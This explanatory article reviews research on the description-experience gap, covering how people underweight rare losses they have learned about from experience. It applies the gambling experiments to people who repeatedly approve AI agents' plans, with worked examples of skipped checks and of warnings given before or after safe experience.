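# The description-experience gap and how people who approve AI plans repeatedly treat rare failures

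## What is the description-experience gap, and who is a repeat approver?

The description-experience gap is a difference in how people treat a rare event depending on how they learned about it. People who read the event's probability tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn about it by watching a series of outcomes tend to choose as if it were less likely than it is. Psychologists established the gap in the early 2000s using gambles for small amounts of money, and have since reported similar gaps in areas including consumer choice, financial risk-taking and medical judgment.

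The gap may matter when people approve what an AI system proposes to do, which has become a common task. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files or sending email, and many agents pause for a person's approval before they act. That person may have a written warning that a small share of plans go badly wrong, and may also remember a hundred plans that went well. The original gambling experiments weren't designed to test whether such memories make people take the warning less seriously, but they provide the concepts and most of the numbers.

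*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the description-experience gap with a childhood vaccine. Parents who looked up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis on a US government website read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has seizures. Doctors can read the same figures, but they have also vaccinated many children, and few have seen either reaction. If people weigh a rare event differently when they have read about it than when they have repeatedly seen it not happen, parents and doctors may disagree about the vaccine even though both have the facts right.

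Parents in this position make a decision from description, which is a choice based on stated outcomes and probabilities. A decision from experience is a choice based on outcomes the person has observed, without relying on stated probabilities. For example, people usually cross a busy street or decide whether to back up a hard drive without looking up the odds.

### Expected value and the weight of small probabilities

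To say that people give a rare event too much or too little weight, one needs a standard for the right amount. The usual standard is expected value. To find the expected value of an option, multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add the results:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Suppose a person must choose between losing 3 points for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and otherwise losing nothing. The gamble's expected value is 0.1 × −32 = −3.2, so the sure loss is slightly better.

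People often depart from this standard. The best-known account of how they do so is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In prospect theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. These weights are too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. Hertwig and Erev noted in *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (2009) that this would explain why the same people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. They give too much weight to the tiny chance of winning and to the tiny chance of damage.

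The choice between −3 and the 10% chance of −32 shows what weights can do. Someone who treats the 10% as if it were 15% values the gamble at −4.8 and gladly accepts the sure loss. Someone who treats it as 5% values the gamble at −1.6 and takes it. (This leaves aside a further complication in prospect theory, that the value people attach to money does not grow in step with the amount.)

Researchers cannot observe decision weights directly, so they infer them from choices. Overweighting an event means choosing as if it were more likely than it is, and underweighting it means choosing as if it were less likely. Both terms describe choices and leave open what people believe about the event's probability.

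### Three ways to study experience in the laboratory

Most of the experiments use what researchers call a computerized money machine. A participant sees two unmarked buttons on a screen. Each button has a fixed set of outcomes and probabilities, and each press draws one outcome at random. The participant knows nothing about the odds at the start. Researchers have used the machine in three ways.

In free sampling, participants first press either button as often as they like, at no cost and for no reward. When they feel they have seen enough, they choose one button for a single draw that counts for real money.

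In repeated choice with feedback on the chosen option, participants gain or lose points with every press and see only the result of the button they pressed. They can learn about the other button only by giving up whatever their favored button would have earned.

In repeated choice with feedback on both options, every press still counts toward the participant's earnings, but the screen also shows what the other button would have paid. The participant therefore no longer has to trade off earning against learning about the other button. After a hundred rounds, they have seen a hundred outcomes from each button, regardless of which one they pressed each time.

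A comparison group sees the same options with all the outcomes and probabilities written out. Hertwig and Erev compared the four procedures on six problems, with 20 people in each, and the three experience methods gave the same pattern. People who learned from experience tended to take a gamble that usually paid off and avoid one that rarely did. People who read the odds tended to do the opposite in both cases.

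### The founding experiments

Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback‐based decisions and their limited correspondence to description‐based decisions*, studied people whose only information was feedback on their own earlier choices. In two of the problems, participants chose 400 times between a sure 3 points and a 10% chance of 32 points. The points were gains in one condition and losses in another. Participants took the gamble in 28% of choices for gains and 60% for losses.

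Underweighting rare outcomes can explain both these two figures and the results of another pair of problems in the same study. The second pair offered a choice between 9 points for sure and a 90% chance of 10 points, again as gains or as losses. Participants took the gamble in 56% of choices with gains and 37% with losses. The first two figures alone could mean that people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, but here participants took more risk with gains, so a general taste for or against risk cannot explain both pairs. In all four problems, participants leaned toward the option that would look better if the rare outcome hardly counted.

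An even simpler rule also describes this tendency. Blavatskyy (2003), in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, examined eight of the problems and found that the majority choice throughout matched the rule of picking the option more likely to give the higher payoff on any one try. In the one problem where the rule predicts a tie, the choices split 49% to 51%.

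But Barron and Erev's procedure differed from the usual description experiment in two ways. Their participants learned from outcomes, and they chose hundreds of times instead of once. Either difference might have caused the result. Hertwig and colleagues separated the two with free sampling, in which people learn from outcomes but make only one choice that counts.

The participants were 100 students at the Technion, a technical university in Haifa. Half of them read the odds and half sampled from the buttons. Each student faced three of six problems, so each figure below for these two groups comes from 25 people. Students earned $4.50 for coming and two cents for each point. Those who sampled drew a median of only 15 times per problem, counting both buttons.

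The table shows the percentage of choices that went to the gamble. The figures for stated odds and free sampling come from Hertwig and colleagues, and those for repeated choice come from Barron and Erev.

| The choice | Stated odds | Free sampling, then one choice | Repeated choice with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for sure, or take a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% | 60% |
| Win 3 for sure, or take a 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% | 28% |
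| Win 3 for sure, or take an 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% | 63% |

The two groups of students differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the six problems. The difference was in the predicted direction in all six and statistically significant in five. The sampling group's choices also had a correlation of 0.93 across problems with those in Barron and Erev's study. Learning from outcomes therefore seems to be enough to produce the gap, even without repeated choices.

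Experience made people choose worse when the rare outcome should have decided the choice, but not in general. In the first row of the table, the rare outcome is a loss of 32, and twice as many students accepted that risk after sampling as after reading about it. In the last row, the gamble has the higher expected value (3.2 against 3), and students who had sampled took it far more often than students who had read the odds.

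### How large the gap is

An average difference of 36 points in a study of 100 students was likely to shrink with more data, and it did. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled the raw data from 80 data sets that used sampling. The data included about 45,000 choices from experience by 4,400 people and about 31,000 choices from description by 2,208 people.

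One measure of the description-experience gap is how often people choose as if they underweight the rare event. On this measure, people who learned from experience and people who learned from description differed by an average of 9.7 percentage points, and the gap appeared in 21 of 33 data sets. The other measure is how often choices match the predictions of cumulative prospect theory, the later version of prospect theory. Agreement was 13.4 percentage points lower after experience than after description, and the gap appeared in 29 of 35 data sets. Correcting for studies that might have gone unpublished did not change the conclusion.

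The average gap differs greatly between kinds of choice. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff (2021) report that the meta-analysis found an average gap of 18.7 points when one option is safe and the other is risky, meaning that it has more than one possible outcome. A gap of that size would mean, for example, that if 40% of people took a gamble after reading the odds, about 59% would take it after experience. When both options are risky, the average gap is 7 points. Across both kinds of choice, it is 13.3 points for rare events with a probability of 5% or less. The 2018 paper's own summary gives slightly different figures for the two kinds of choice, 20.2 and 7.5 points.

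The weaker result for two risky options matters because such choices made up 72% of those in the comparison. For these choices, the gap was only about 2 points on the measure that counts underweighting directly. Wulff and colleagues suggest this is partly because, when both options contain a rare event, people may underweight both, and the effects can cancel. Many such problems are also poor tests, because the competing accounts predict the same choice.

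Someone who approves plans all day makes choices that have consequences each time, so repeated choice with feedback on the chosen option matches their situation more closely than sampling does. Wulff and colleagues ran a smaller comparison of published results for this kind of choice. Hertwig and Wulff report the gap as 22.7 points when a risky option faces a safe one and 7.9 when both are risky, much the same pattern as in sampling.

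Hertwig and colleagues originally counted an event as rare if its probability was 20% or less, a cutoff they called somewhat arbitrary. In the pooled data, the gap grew as the event became rarer, at least for choices between a risky and a safe option.

### What people choose and what they believe

Hertwig and Erev's review found that when researchers asked people how often a rare event had come up in their samples, the answers were about right or a little too high. This is evidence against the idea that people underweight a rare loss because they think it almost never happens.

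Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, showed both tendencies in the same people. Twenty-four students chose 100 times between losing 3 points for sure and a 15% chance of losing 20. The two options have the same expected value. Students saw the results of both options after every choice, and from round 51 they also estimated the chance that the 20-point loss would appear next.

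The students estimated the chance of the loss at 27% on average, but it had appeared in about 16% of rounds. They still took the gamble in 80% of those rounds. By their own estimate, the gamble had an expected loss of 5.4 points (0.27 × 20), compared with a sure loss of 3. Fifteen of the 24 students overestimated the chance of the loss but chose as if they underweighted it. The results were similar in a follow-up with 40 other students, 400 rounds and different payoffs. Their average estimate was 22% for an event with a true probability of 15%, and they chose the risky option 81% of the time.

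Beliefs still had some influence. In 36 of 49 rounds, students who thought the loss more likely were less inclined to gamble. But students took far more risk than their estimates would justify.

To find out whether experience has made approvers careless, one has to look at what they do. When asked how often plans fail, they may repeat the official figure correctly, or name a higher one, and still behave as if the failure would not happen.

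### The repeat approver

A repeat approver is a person who accepts or rejects many proposals from the same AI system and sees how most of them turn out. Examples include a programmer who supervises a coding agent through the working day and a clerk who signs off on payments that an agent has prepared. Rare failures here are serious bad outcomes that follow only a small share of approvals, such as a deleted database or a large payment to the wrong account.

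People approve an AI agent's actions in two main ways. With a permission prompt, a person decides whether to allow one action, such as running a command. With plan approval, a person decides whether to accept several proposed actions before the agent takes any of them. For example, an agent moving a company's records to a new system might present a ten-step plan and wait for approval, or it might start work and stop for permission at each step.

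The two forms give approvers different kinds of experience. Permission prompts come often, each covers little, and the result usually appears within seconds, so a person can approve hundreds without incident in a few days. Plans come less often and cover more. A mistake in the fourth step may not show until after the tenth, or until a week later, and the approver may never connect it with the plan.

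The same danger also looks smaller when it is divided among more approvals. Suppose a plan has ten steps and a 0.5% chance of serious failure, spread evenly so that each step has a chance of about 0.05%. Someone who approves whole plans would see one failure in about 200 approvals on average, while someone who answers a permission prompt for each step would see one in about 2,000. A warning that includes a probability should therefore make clear whether it applies to one action or the whole plan.

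Participants in the founding experiments either read the odds or learned from outcomes. A repeat approver may have both a long record of outcomes and a stated risk, which is a probability or warning of failure given in words or numbers. The approver is therefore more like the doctor in the vaccine example than like either group of students, and we can't tell from the size of the gap between those groups alone how much a warning will influence the approver.

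### A plan with a 0.5% chance of failure

In a simple example, an AI agent proposes a series of plans, each with a stated 0.5% chance of a failure that causes a loss of 400 units. The approver can accept each plan at once or check it closely first, which takes 1 unit of time and effort. The example assumes that a close check always catches the failure and that the stated 0.5% is correct for every plan. In real work, a long run without failures might be a good reason to doubt that figure.

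Skipping the check loses 0.005 × 400 = 2 units per plan on average, while checking takes 1 unit. An approver who wants to keep average losses low should therefore check every plan, which saves about 100 units over 100 plans.

What the approver sees is another matter. The probability that 100 unchecked plans all succeed is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.61:

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.606

About 61% of people who skip 100 checks see no failure. They lose nothing, while a colleague who checked every plan has spent 100 units on checks that found nothing. About 30% see exactly one failure and lose 400 units. The remaining 9% see two or more and lose at least 800. The average loss is 200 units, but no individual loses that amount. An approver has to skip 139 checks before the chance of having seen a failure passes one half, and even after 500, about 8% of approvers would still have seen none.

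The approver gets plenty of feedback, but it does not correct this quickly. Someone who skips the check learns the result of both options, much like a participant who sees both buttons. A check would have saved 400 units if the plan fails and wasted 1 if it succeeds. Because 199 plans out of 200 succeed, the feedback almost always favors skipping the check. An approver who followed Blavatskyy's rule of picking whichever option turns out better most of the time would never check.

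In its structure this is the loss problem from the founding experiments: a small sure cost against a small chance of a large one. It also belongs to the type of choice, safe against risky, in which the gap is widest. (If a check could miss failures, both options would be risky, and the laboratory results would lead one to expect a smaller gap.)

The laboratory percentages can't safely be applied to the example, for two reasons. First, the rarest event in the founding experiments had a probability of 2.5%, five times the figure in the example. Second, the options in the loss problem were close in expected value, so a slight underweighting is enough to change the choice. A 10% chance of losing 32 becomes better than a sure loss of 3 as soon as a person treats the 10% as anything below about 9.4%. In the example, the check stops being worthwhile only when the approver treats the risk as less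 than 1 in 400 (0.25%), half the stated figure. An approver who underweighted the failure by a third would still have reason to check every plan.

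## Why do people underweight rare events they have learned about from experience?

People underweight rare events partly because most short runs of experience contain none. If a plan has a 5% chance of failing, someone who has watched ten plans has probably seen ten successes. That person may weigh the evidence correctly and still choose as if failure were impossible. Researchers broadly agree that this explains a good part of the description-experience gap, but they disagree about whether it explains nearly all of it. The answer matters for repeat approvers because they build up far more experience than participants in most experiments do, and more experience would correct the error if short records were its only cause.

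### How long a rare event takes to appear

Suppose an event has the same probability p on every try, whatever happened before. The probability that it doesn't occur in k tries is (1 − p)ᵏ. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, works out when this probability is above one half, so that most people with k observations have never seen the event:

(1 − p)ᵏ > 0.5

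Taking logarithms of both sides gives k × log(1 − p) > log(0.5). Because log(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

k < log(0.5) / log(1 − p)

If an event has a probability of 5%, most samples of 13 or fewer observations do not include it. If an AI agent's plans fail 0.5% of the time, most samples of 138 or fewer plans include no failures. For rare events, this maximum sample size is roughly 0.7 divided by the event's probability, so an event half as likely takes about twice as long to appear.

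The table applies the same formula to several probabilities.

| Probability of the event on each try | Tries needed for an even chance of seeing it | Tries needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 90 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 919 |
| 0.02% (2 in 10,000) | 3,466 | 23,024 |

The last row is an example from Hertwig and Wulff. The vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes fever-related seizures in at least 2 of every 10,000 children. At that rate, a doctor who gives 20 doses a week would need more than three years to have an even chance of seeing one case, and about 22 years to be nearly certain of it.

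Averaged across people, small samples show a rare event at its true rate. If an event has a 5% chance of happening on each try, about 51% of people never see it in 13 tries, while the rest see it at least once, which is more than 5% of the time. An approver whose first failure comes on the third plan has seen a 33% failure rate so far. But with 13 or fewer tries, people who see the event too rarely outnumber those who see it too often.

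### Do unrepresentative samples explain the whole gap?

Sampling error is the difference between what a sample contains and the true probabilities. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that it accounts for almost all of what Hertwig and colleagues had found with free sampling. Using the original data, they worked out which option prospect theory predicted for each participant who had sampled. The predictions matched 27% of choices when they used the true probabilities and 69% when they used the proportions each participant had seen. Among participants who had read the odds, the predictions matched 63% of choices.

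One of the original problems shows why the difference is so large. People chose between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3 points. The first option has a slightly higher expected value (0.8 against 0.75), so choosing the second counts as underweighting the rare event. But if 100 people draw eight times from each option, about 82 of them will see only zeros from the first and have no reason to choose it.

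Fox and Hadar also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates followed the observed proportions closely, with a median correlation of 0.97, and 63% of choices matched what prospect theory predicts from those estimates. On this account, people who learn from experience treat small probabilities much as other people do, but they have seen an unrepresentative set of outcomes.

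A larger experiment at the University of Nottingham supports much of this. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested four possible causes with 198 participants. Each participant chose between sums of money and gambles on a deck of cards. In one deck, 10% of the cards paid £16 and the rest paid nothing.

The first group read the percentages. The second turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on screen when choosing, so it had the same information as the first group in a different form. The third saw the whole deck but had no record, which tested the effect of memory. The fourth had the record but did not know that it covered the whole deck, which tested whether people dislike uncertainty about the odds. The last group was like the fourth but saw only 18 cards,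 in proportions that could not exactly match the deck.

Overall, experience lowered the share of choices consistent with overweighting by 9.35 percentage points, close to the average in the earlier meta-analysis. Each cause had an effect in the expected direction, but only seeing too few of the rare cards had a statistically significant effect by itself.

Cubitt and colleagues then estimated how much weight each participant gave to each probability. Participants who had seen a whole deck generally gave rare events too much weight, as readers did. There was some sign that participants with no record to consult gave small chances of winning less weight than readers did, but it was not clear that they gave them too little.

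Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, reached a similar result with 89 students and urns of 20 balls. Students who drew every ball overweighted rare outcomes less than students who read what the urn contained, but the study found no convincing evidence that they underweighted chances of 5% or 10%.

Aydogan and Gao also explain how averaging across people can exaggerate the gap. Suppose the true probability is 10%, and each person draws five times. Roughly half see no rare event, and most of the rest see one, which looks like a 20% chance. Suppose also that people treat a 10% chance as if it were 19% and a 20% chance as if it were 26%. A group that reads the odds acts on 19%. In the group that samples, half act on zero and half on 26%, for an average of 13%. The sampling group seems to give the rare event less weight, although everyone in both groups converts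 probabilities into weights the same way.

Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, point out that the groups also differ in how precisely they know the probability. Someone who reads that a probability is 20% knows it exactly, while someone who has seen one success in five tries can only estimate it.

They give the example of a manager choosing between an old product that earns $2 million and a new one that earns either $12 million or nothing. If the new product has a known 20% chance of success, it is worth $2.4 million on average and is the better choice. But suppose the manager only knows that one of five launches by other firms succeeded. If every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, there is a 26% chance that the true rate is below 16.7%, where the old product becomes better. This makes keeping the old product easier to defend than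 if the manager knew the chance was 20%.

To measure how much this matters, Klingebiel and Zhu added a group that read a record of draws made by someone else. Across two experiments with 513 participants in total, the difference between reading a record and reading exact probabilities made up 33% of the gap, and drawing the sample oneself made up the rest. The effect of drawing was not statistically significant by itself, but the estimate was imprecise. The odds of choosing as if underweighting rare events were 1.36 times as high for people who drew their own sample as for people who read a record, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.95.

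### Gaps that remain when people have seen enough

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013). In this study, 121 students in the Boston area chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, such as a 10% chance of $40. Barron and Ursino first adjusted the small prize until each student, reading the odds, found the two about equally attractive. Some students then read the odds again, while others drew all 100 balls from each of two boxes, most of them keeping a tally. Students who read the odds chose the unlikely prize 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who drew every ball.

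Sampling error cannot explain that difference, because the students had seen every possible outcome in its true proportion. But as Aydogan and Gao note, the comparison shows only that these students gave the rare prize less weight than readers did, not that they gave it less weight than its probability warranted.

The case for actual underweighting is stronger when people choose repeatedly and see the results. Barron and Ursino reanalyzed six problems from Barron and Erev's experiments, in which participants chose 400 times. They kept only the participants who had seen the rare outcome about as often as its probability implied, which was roughly half of them. In four of the problems, these participants' choices did not differ significantly from the full group's. In the other two, they chose the option with the higher expected value more often than the full group did, but the typical participant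 still chose the other option most of the time.

The experiment described earlier, with a 15% chance of losing 20 points, also rules out sampling error. Barron and Ursino explain that every student saw the same 100 rounds, with the large loss in exactly 15 of them, whichever option the student chose. The students still took the gamble in 74% of rounds. (Some of this could reflect a taste for gambling to avoid a sure loss, which is common when people read the odds too.)

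By 2014, researchers from both sides had reached some agreement. Craig Fox, Ralph Hertwig and Ido Erev all co-wrote the review *Beware of black swans* (de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2014). *Beware of black swans* concluded that sampling error may contribute to the gap but that a smaller gap persists without it.

The review also suggests that part of the remaining gap may come from how the information is laid out, whether or not people learned it from experience. Suppose a 12-sided die pays $150 on a 1 or a 2 and nothing otherwise. People who read that description tend to choose as prospect theory predicts, but people who see a table with a line for each of the 12 results, ten of them reading "$0", choose more like people who have learned from experience. The table shows the same odds, but the common outcome takes up most of the reader's attention.

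The experiments suggest that unrepresentative samples explain most of the gap when people sample first and then choose once. The rest may mean only that experience makes people overweight rare events less. Repeated choice, which is closer to what approvers do, seems different. Barron and Ursino cite a direct comparison by Adrian Camilleri and Ben Newell that found strong evidence of underweighting in repeated choice but not in free sampling. Explaining this result requires a reason why people would keep underweighting an event they have seen several times.

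### Reliance on small samples

The leading explanation is reliance on small samples, the hypothesis that people choose by recalling only a few past outcomes, even when they have seen many. If so, the earlier formula applies with k as the number of outcomes a person recalls instead of the number they have seen.

Suppose an approver has watched 200 plans, one of which failed, and thinks back to ten of them at random before deciding whether to check the next plan. There is a 95% chance that the failure is not among those ten and so has no influence on the decision, even though the approver hasn't forgotten it and could give the right failure rate if asked. This would fit the earlier finding that people can overestimate a loss and still choose as if they underweight it, although Barron and Ursino say they have no clear explanation for that result.

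The hypothesis has predicted behavior well. In a series of competitions, researchers submitted models to predict choices in new experiments. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, report that in the best models, people remember many outcomes but base each choice on a few of them.

A simpler explanation is that people pay attention mainly to what happened last. One can write this as a rule for updating the value of an option after each round:

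Qₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)Qₜ + αRₜ

Here Qₜ is the person's current estimate of the option's value, Rₜ is the payoff in the latest round, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the latest payoff counts. If α is 0.9, a loss has a weight of 90% in the estimate right after it happens, 9% one round later and under 1% the round after that. Such a person would avoid the option briefly and then behave almost as if the loss had never happened.

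Erev and colleagues compared the two explanations using data from 246 online participants, who chose among three buttons for 100 rounds at a time and saw what every button paid. Two of the buttons usually paid a small amount, but one lost 20 points in 3% of rounds and the other did so in 6%. An earlier analysis had applied the updating rule to these data and concluded that 32% of participants were extremely short-sighted, with an α of at least 0.85.

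Erev and colleagues replaced the updating rule with a model that averages a few past rounds chosen at random. They fitted both models to each person's choices under some payoffs, then predicted that person's choices under others. The random-sample model predicted better for 157 of the 246 participants, or 64%.

The random-sample model also came closer than the updating rule to how strongly people reacted to the latest result. People chose a typical button 16 percentage points more often after a round in which it had paid best than after other rounds. The updating rule implied a difference of 41 points, while the random-sample model was about right. Erev and colleagues caution that this makes the model a better approximation of people's choices but does not prove that people draw memories at random.

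The experiment also shows how this tendency can undermine an attempt to make people safer. The researchers tried to make the safe button more attractive by reducing the usual payoff of the less dangerous risky button, as a tax on reckless behavior might. In one group, the reduction was larger, so the more dangerous button now usually gave the most points. Many participants switched to it, and the rate of 20-point losses rose from 2.6% to 3.8% of rounds.

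### Looking for patterns, and the wavy recency effect

People may remember many outcomes but use only a few of them when they make a choice. In *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) propose that this is because people look for patterns and base a choice on past occasions that resemble the present one, which may be few.

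Erev illustrates this with a button that pays −1, −1, −1, +2, repeats that sequence twice, and then pays −1 three more times. Another button always pays 0. The first button has lost an average of 0.4 points per round, but it is tempting to press it next because a win has followed every earlier run of three losses. That judgment uses only three of the 15 rounds, though it is a good one if the payoffs follow a pattern. Plonsky and colleagues found that when conditions change over time, rounds that followed the same sequence of outcomes are often a better guide than the most recent rounds. But when the outcomes are random, the same habit ignores most of what a person has learned.

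This way of choosing has an odd consequence after a rare loss. Suppose a gamble wins 1 point in 90% of rounds and loses 10 in the rest, so it loses slightly on average, and the alternative always gives 0. In round 64, someone whose last three rounds were all wins can look back on about 44 earlier rounds that also followed three wins, and several of those were probably losses.

A three-round sequence that includes a loss is rare, so someone who has just seen one can find fewer than five earlier rounds that followed the same sequence. Those few rounds probably do not include another loss, which makes the gamble look good. Erev calculated that the gamble's average payoff in the similar rounds is positive about 60% of the time after a recent loss and just under 50% of the time after three wins. A recent loss can therefore make people more willing to gamble.

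Experiments have found that people are less careful soon after a rare loss than they are later, which researchers call the wavy recency effect. Erev reports data from 128 people who chose between a gamble and a sure payoff of zero for 100 rounds, with feedback on both options. After a rare, large loss, people were most likely to choose the gamble three rounds later and least likely to choose it 11 to 16 rounds later. If people reacted only to the latest outcomes, they would be most careful immediately after the loss and then gradually relax.

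The search for patterns does not fully explain the wavy recency effect. Plonsky and colleagues found that people's choices rose and fell more than a rule based only on matching sequences would predict, so they had to assume that people also sometimes follow trends. *Probability matching, wavy recency, and underweighting of rare events* provides some more direct evidence about pattern search. In it, Schulze, Plonsky and Teodorescu tested three types of task and found that pattern search was associated with both underweighting and the wavy recency effect.

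The effect also depends on which results people see. Plonsky and Erev (2017), in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, found across a wide set of learning experiments that rare losses produced the wave when people saw the results of both options, but not when they saw only the result of the option they had chosen.

Approvers may face either kind of feedback. When they decide whether to check a plan before accepting it, they usually learn the results of both choices. But when they decide whether to accept or reject a plan, they may never learn whether a rejected plan would have worked, because it never runs.

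### The hot-stove effect

When people stop seeing an option's results after they reject it, one bad outcome can have a lasting influence. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot-stove effect, after a cat that sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided even cold stoves.

The effect arises because people have more chance to correct overestimates than underestimates. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, explains that someone who overrates an option will keep choosing it and discover the mistake, while someone who underrates it will stop choosing it and see no further results that could change their mind. Denrell extends the argument to people who choose an option less often instead of abandoning it. They still collect fewer results from it, so the mistake can last longer.

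Suppose two programmers use the same coding agent, whose plans fail 0.5% of the time. One sees a serious failure in the third plan and goes back to doing the work by hand, so the failure rate in this programmer's experience stays at one in three. The other sees no failures in the first 100 plans and keeps using the agent, so this programmer will probably see one eventually and stop thinking that the agent never fails.

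The hot-stove effect makes people look as if they overweight rare losses and underweight rare gains. Someone who tries a 10% chance of winning 32 points may get zero a dozen times, give up, and never learn that the gamble can win. Barron and Ursino therefore showed participants the results of both options, so that the hot-stove effect could not explain the underweighting they found.

Hertwig and Wulff add that the avoidance may not last. How long it lasts depends on whether people can take precautions, how they explain what went wrong, and whether they see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. It is especially likely to fade when people can't avoid the activity. Hertwig and Wulff call the time a person stays alert an "experiential refractory period".

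One of Hertwig and Wulff's examples is a study of young drivers. Rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns were less common for at least two months after a severe collision. In the third month they increased again, though not to their earlier level. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that the collision lost some of its influence as the drivers made more trips without an accident.

### What an approver might do before and after a first failure

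None of these experiments involved people approving an AI system's plans, so what follows is inference. It also does not account for the effect of a warning, which participants in most of them did not receive.

Approvers who have not yet seen a failure can recall only successes, whether they think of ten plans or all of them. All the explanations therefore suggest that they will check less often than the true risk justifies, and the dispute over sampling error doesn't affect this prediction. What they should conclude from those successes is a separate question, because a long run of them is also real evidence about the agent.

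The predicted reaction immediately after a failure depends on whether the approver can stop using the agent. Those who can may do so, and the hot-stove effect could then keep them away long after the problem has been fixed. Those who have to keep using it, and who find out after each plan whether a check was worthwhile, might show something like the wavy recency effect. They would be tempted to skip the check within a few plans, perhaps because another failure so soon feels unlikely, and would become more careful later.

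The exact timing probably wouldn't carry over to approving AI plans, because the 11 to 16 rounds come from games with small losses and only seconds between choices. A deleted database is more like a car crash than a loss of 10 points, and the young drivers became more careful after their collisions.

Approvers who kept using the agent long after the failure would probably become less careful again. Someone who has seen one failure in 300 plans and recalls ten of those plans at random will miss the failure about 97% of the time. This may overstate how quickly approvers become less careful, because people don't necessarily recall disasters at random. Hertwig and Wulff cite experiments in which extreme losses disproportionately influenced later choices, and an approver may remember one deleted database better than any of the 299 successes.

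The hot-stove effect could also change who approves plans. If people who see an agent fail early tend to use it less or stop using it, those who still approve many plans a day will disproportionately be people who have not seen it fail. A company that asked its most active approvers how risky the agent was would then hear mostly from people who had been lucky so far.

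## Does a stated risk still count once people have their own experience?

A stated risk still counts after people have their own experience, but usually less than before. In most experiments that give people both a description and feedback, their choices come to resemble those of people who get only feedback. The description keeps some influence, especially when it mentions something people have not seen happen. Researchers disagree about whether a warning works better if it comes before the experience.

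These experiments are the closest laboratory match to the situation of someone who reads a risk statement after approving many plans that succeeded, though none of the experiments involved AI plans.

### Adding feedback to a fully described risk

Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, had 125 students at two Israeli universities choose 25 times in each of 30 choice problems. The students could read the outcomes and probabilities throughout. They got no feedback on the first five choices in each problem, but after each later choice they saw what both options had paid.

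One problem offered a sure loss of 1 shekel or a 5% chance of losing 20, which have the same expected value. Before feedback, students took the gamble in 48% of choices. In the four later blocks of five choices, they took it in 62% to 64%. Erev's later summary of the same experiment gives slightly different figures, with students taking the gamble in 49% of choices before feedback and 65% after five trials with feedback.

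The students were almost evenly divided at first, so the description alone had not made them especially afraid of the loss. Feedback then made them more likely to choose the gamble, although they could still see the stated 5% risk.

Repeating a choice might have this effect even without feedback, so Erev and colleagues tested another group of 29 students who saw results from the first trial. These students took the same gamble in 71% of their first five choices. Across nine problems with a rare outcome, they gave that outcome less weight as soon as feedback began. The main group gave it slightly more weight over the five choices without feedback. Seeing results therefore seems to cause the change.

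Feedback had much less effect when the gamble was clearly a bad bet. In another problem, students could take 19 shekels for sure or a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 20 and a 10% chance of losing 20. The gamble gave the better result nine times in ten, but its expected value was only 16 shekels. Students chose it 13% of the time before feedback and 20% to 22% of the time afterward.

In the earlier example, an approver can spend 1 unit to check a plan that has a 0.5% chance of losing 400. As in these two problems, a person who takes the risk is 1 unit better off if nothing goes wrong. The average loss from the risk is 1 unit in the first problem (5% of 20), 4 in the second (10% of 40, the difference between winning 20 and losing 20) and 2 in the approver's case (0.5% of 400). The approver's case is therefore between a problem in which most choices became risky and one in which few did.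 But the plan's failure is ten times rarer than the 5% loss, and the experiment did not include losses that rare.

### A warning before or after 50 safe choices

Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested whether it matters when people learn about a danger. Students chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid $0.10. The other paid $0.13 but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing them $15.

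Half of the participants read a warning that gave the probability and size of the loss before they made their first choice. The other half read it after 50 choices, with an added line saying that the risk had been there from the beginning. Both groups had to learn from the results what the buttons usually paid.

By trial 51, both groups had made 50 choices and read the same warning. A person who gave all the information equal weight would take the same amount of risk whichever order it came in. The late group also had almost no reason to doubt the warning after 50 safe results, because a 1 in 1,000 loss has about a 95% chance of not occurring in 50 tries.

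The table shows how often each group chose the risky button in trials 51 to 100.

| Study | Feedback | People analyzed | Warned at the start | Warned after 50 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chosen button only | 58 | 44% | 63% |
| 2 | Both buttons | 60 | 53% | 80% |
| 3 | Both buttons, with any $15 loss charged at the end | 46 | 46% | 71% |

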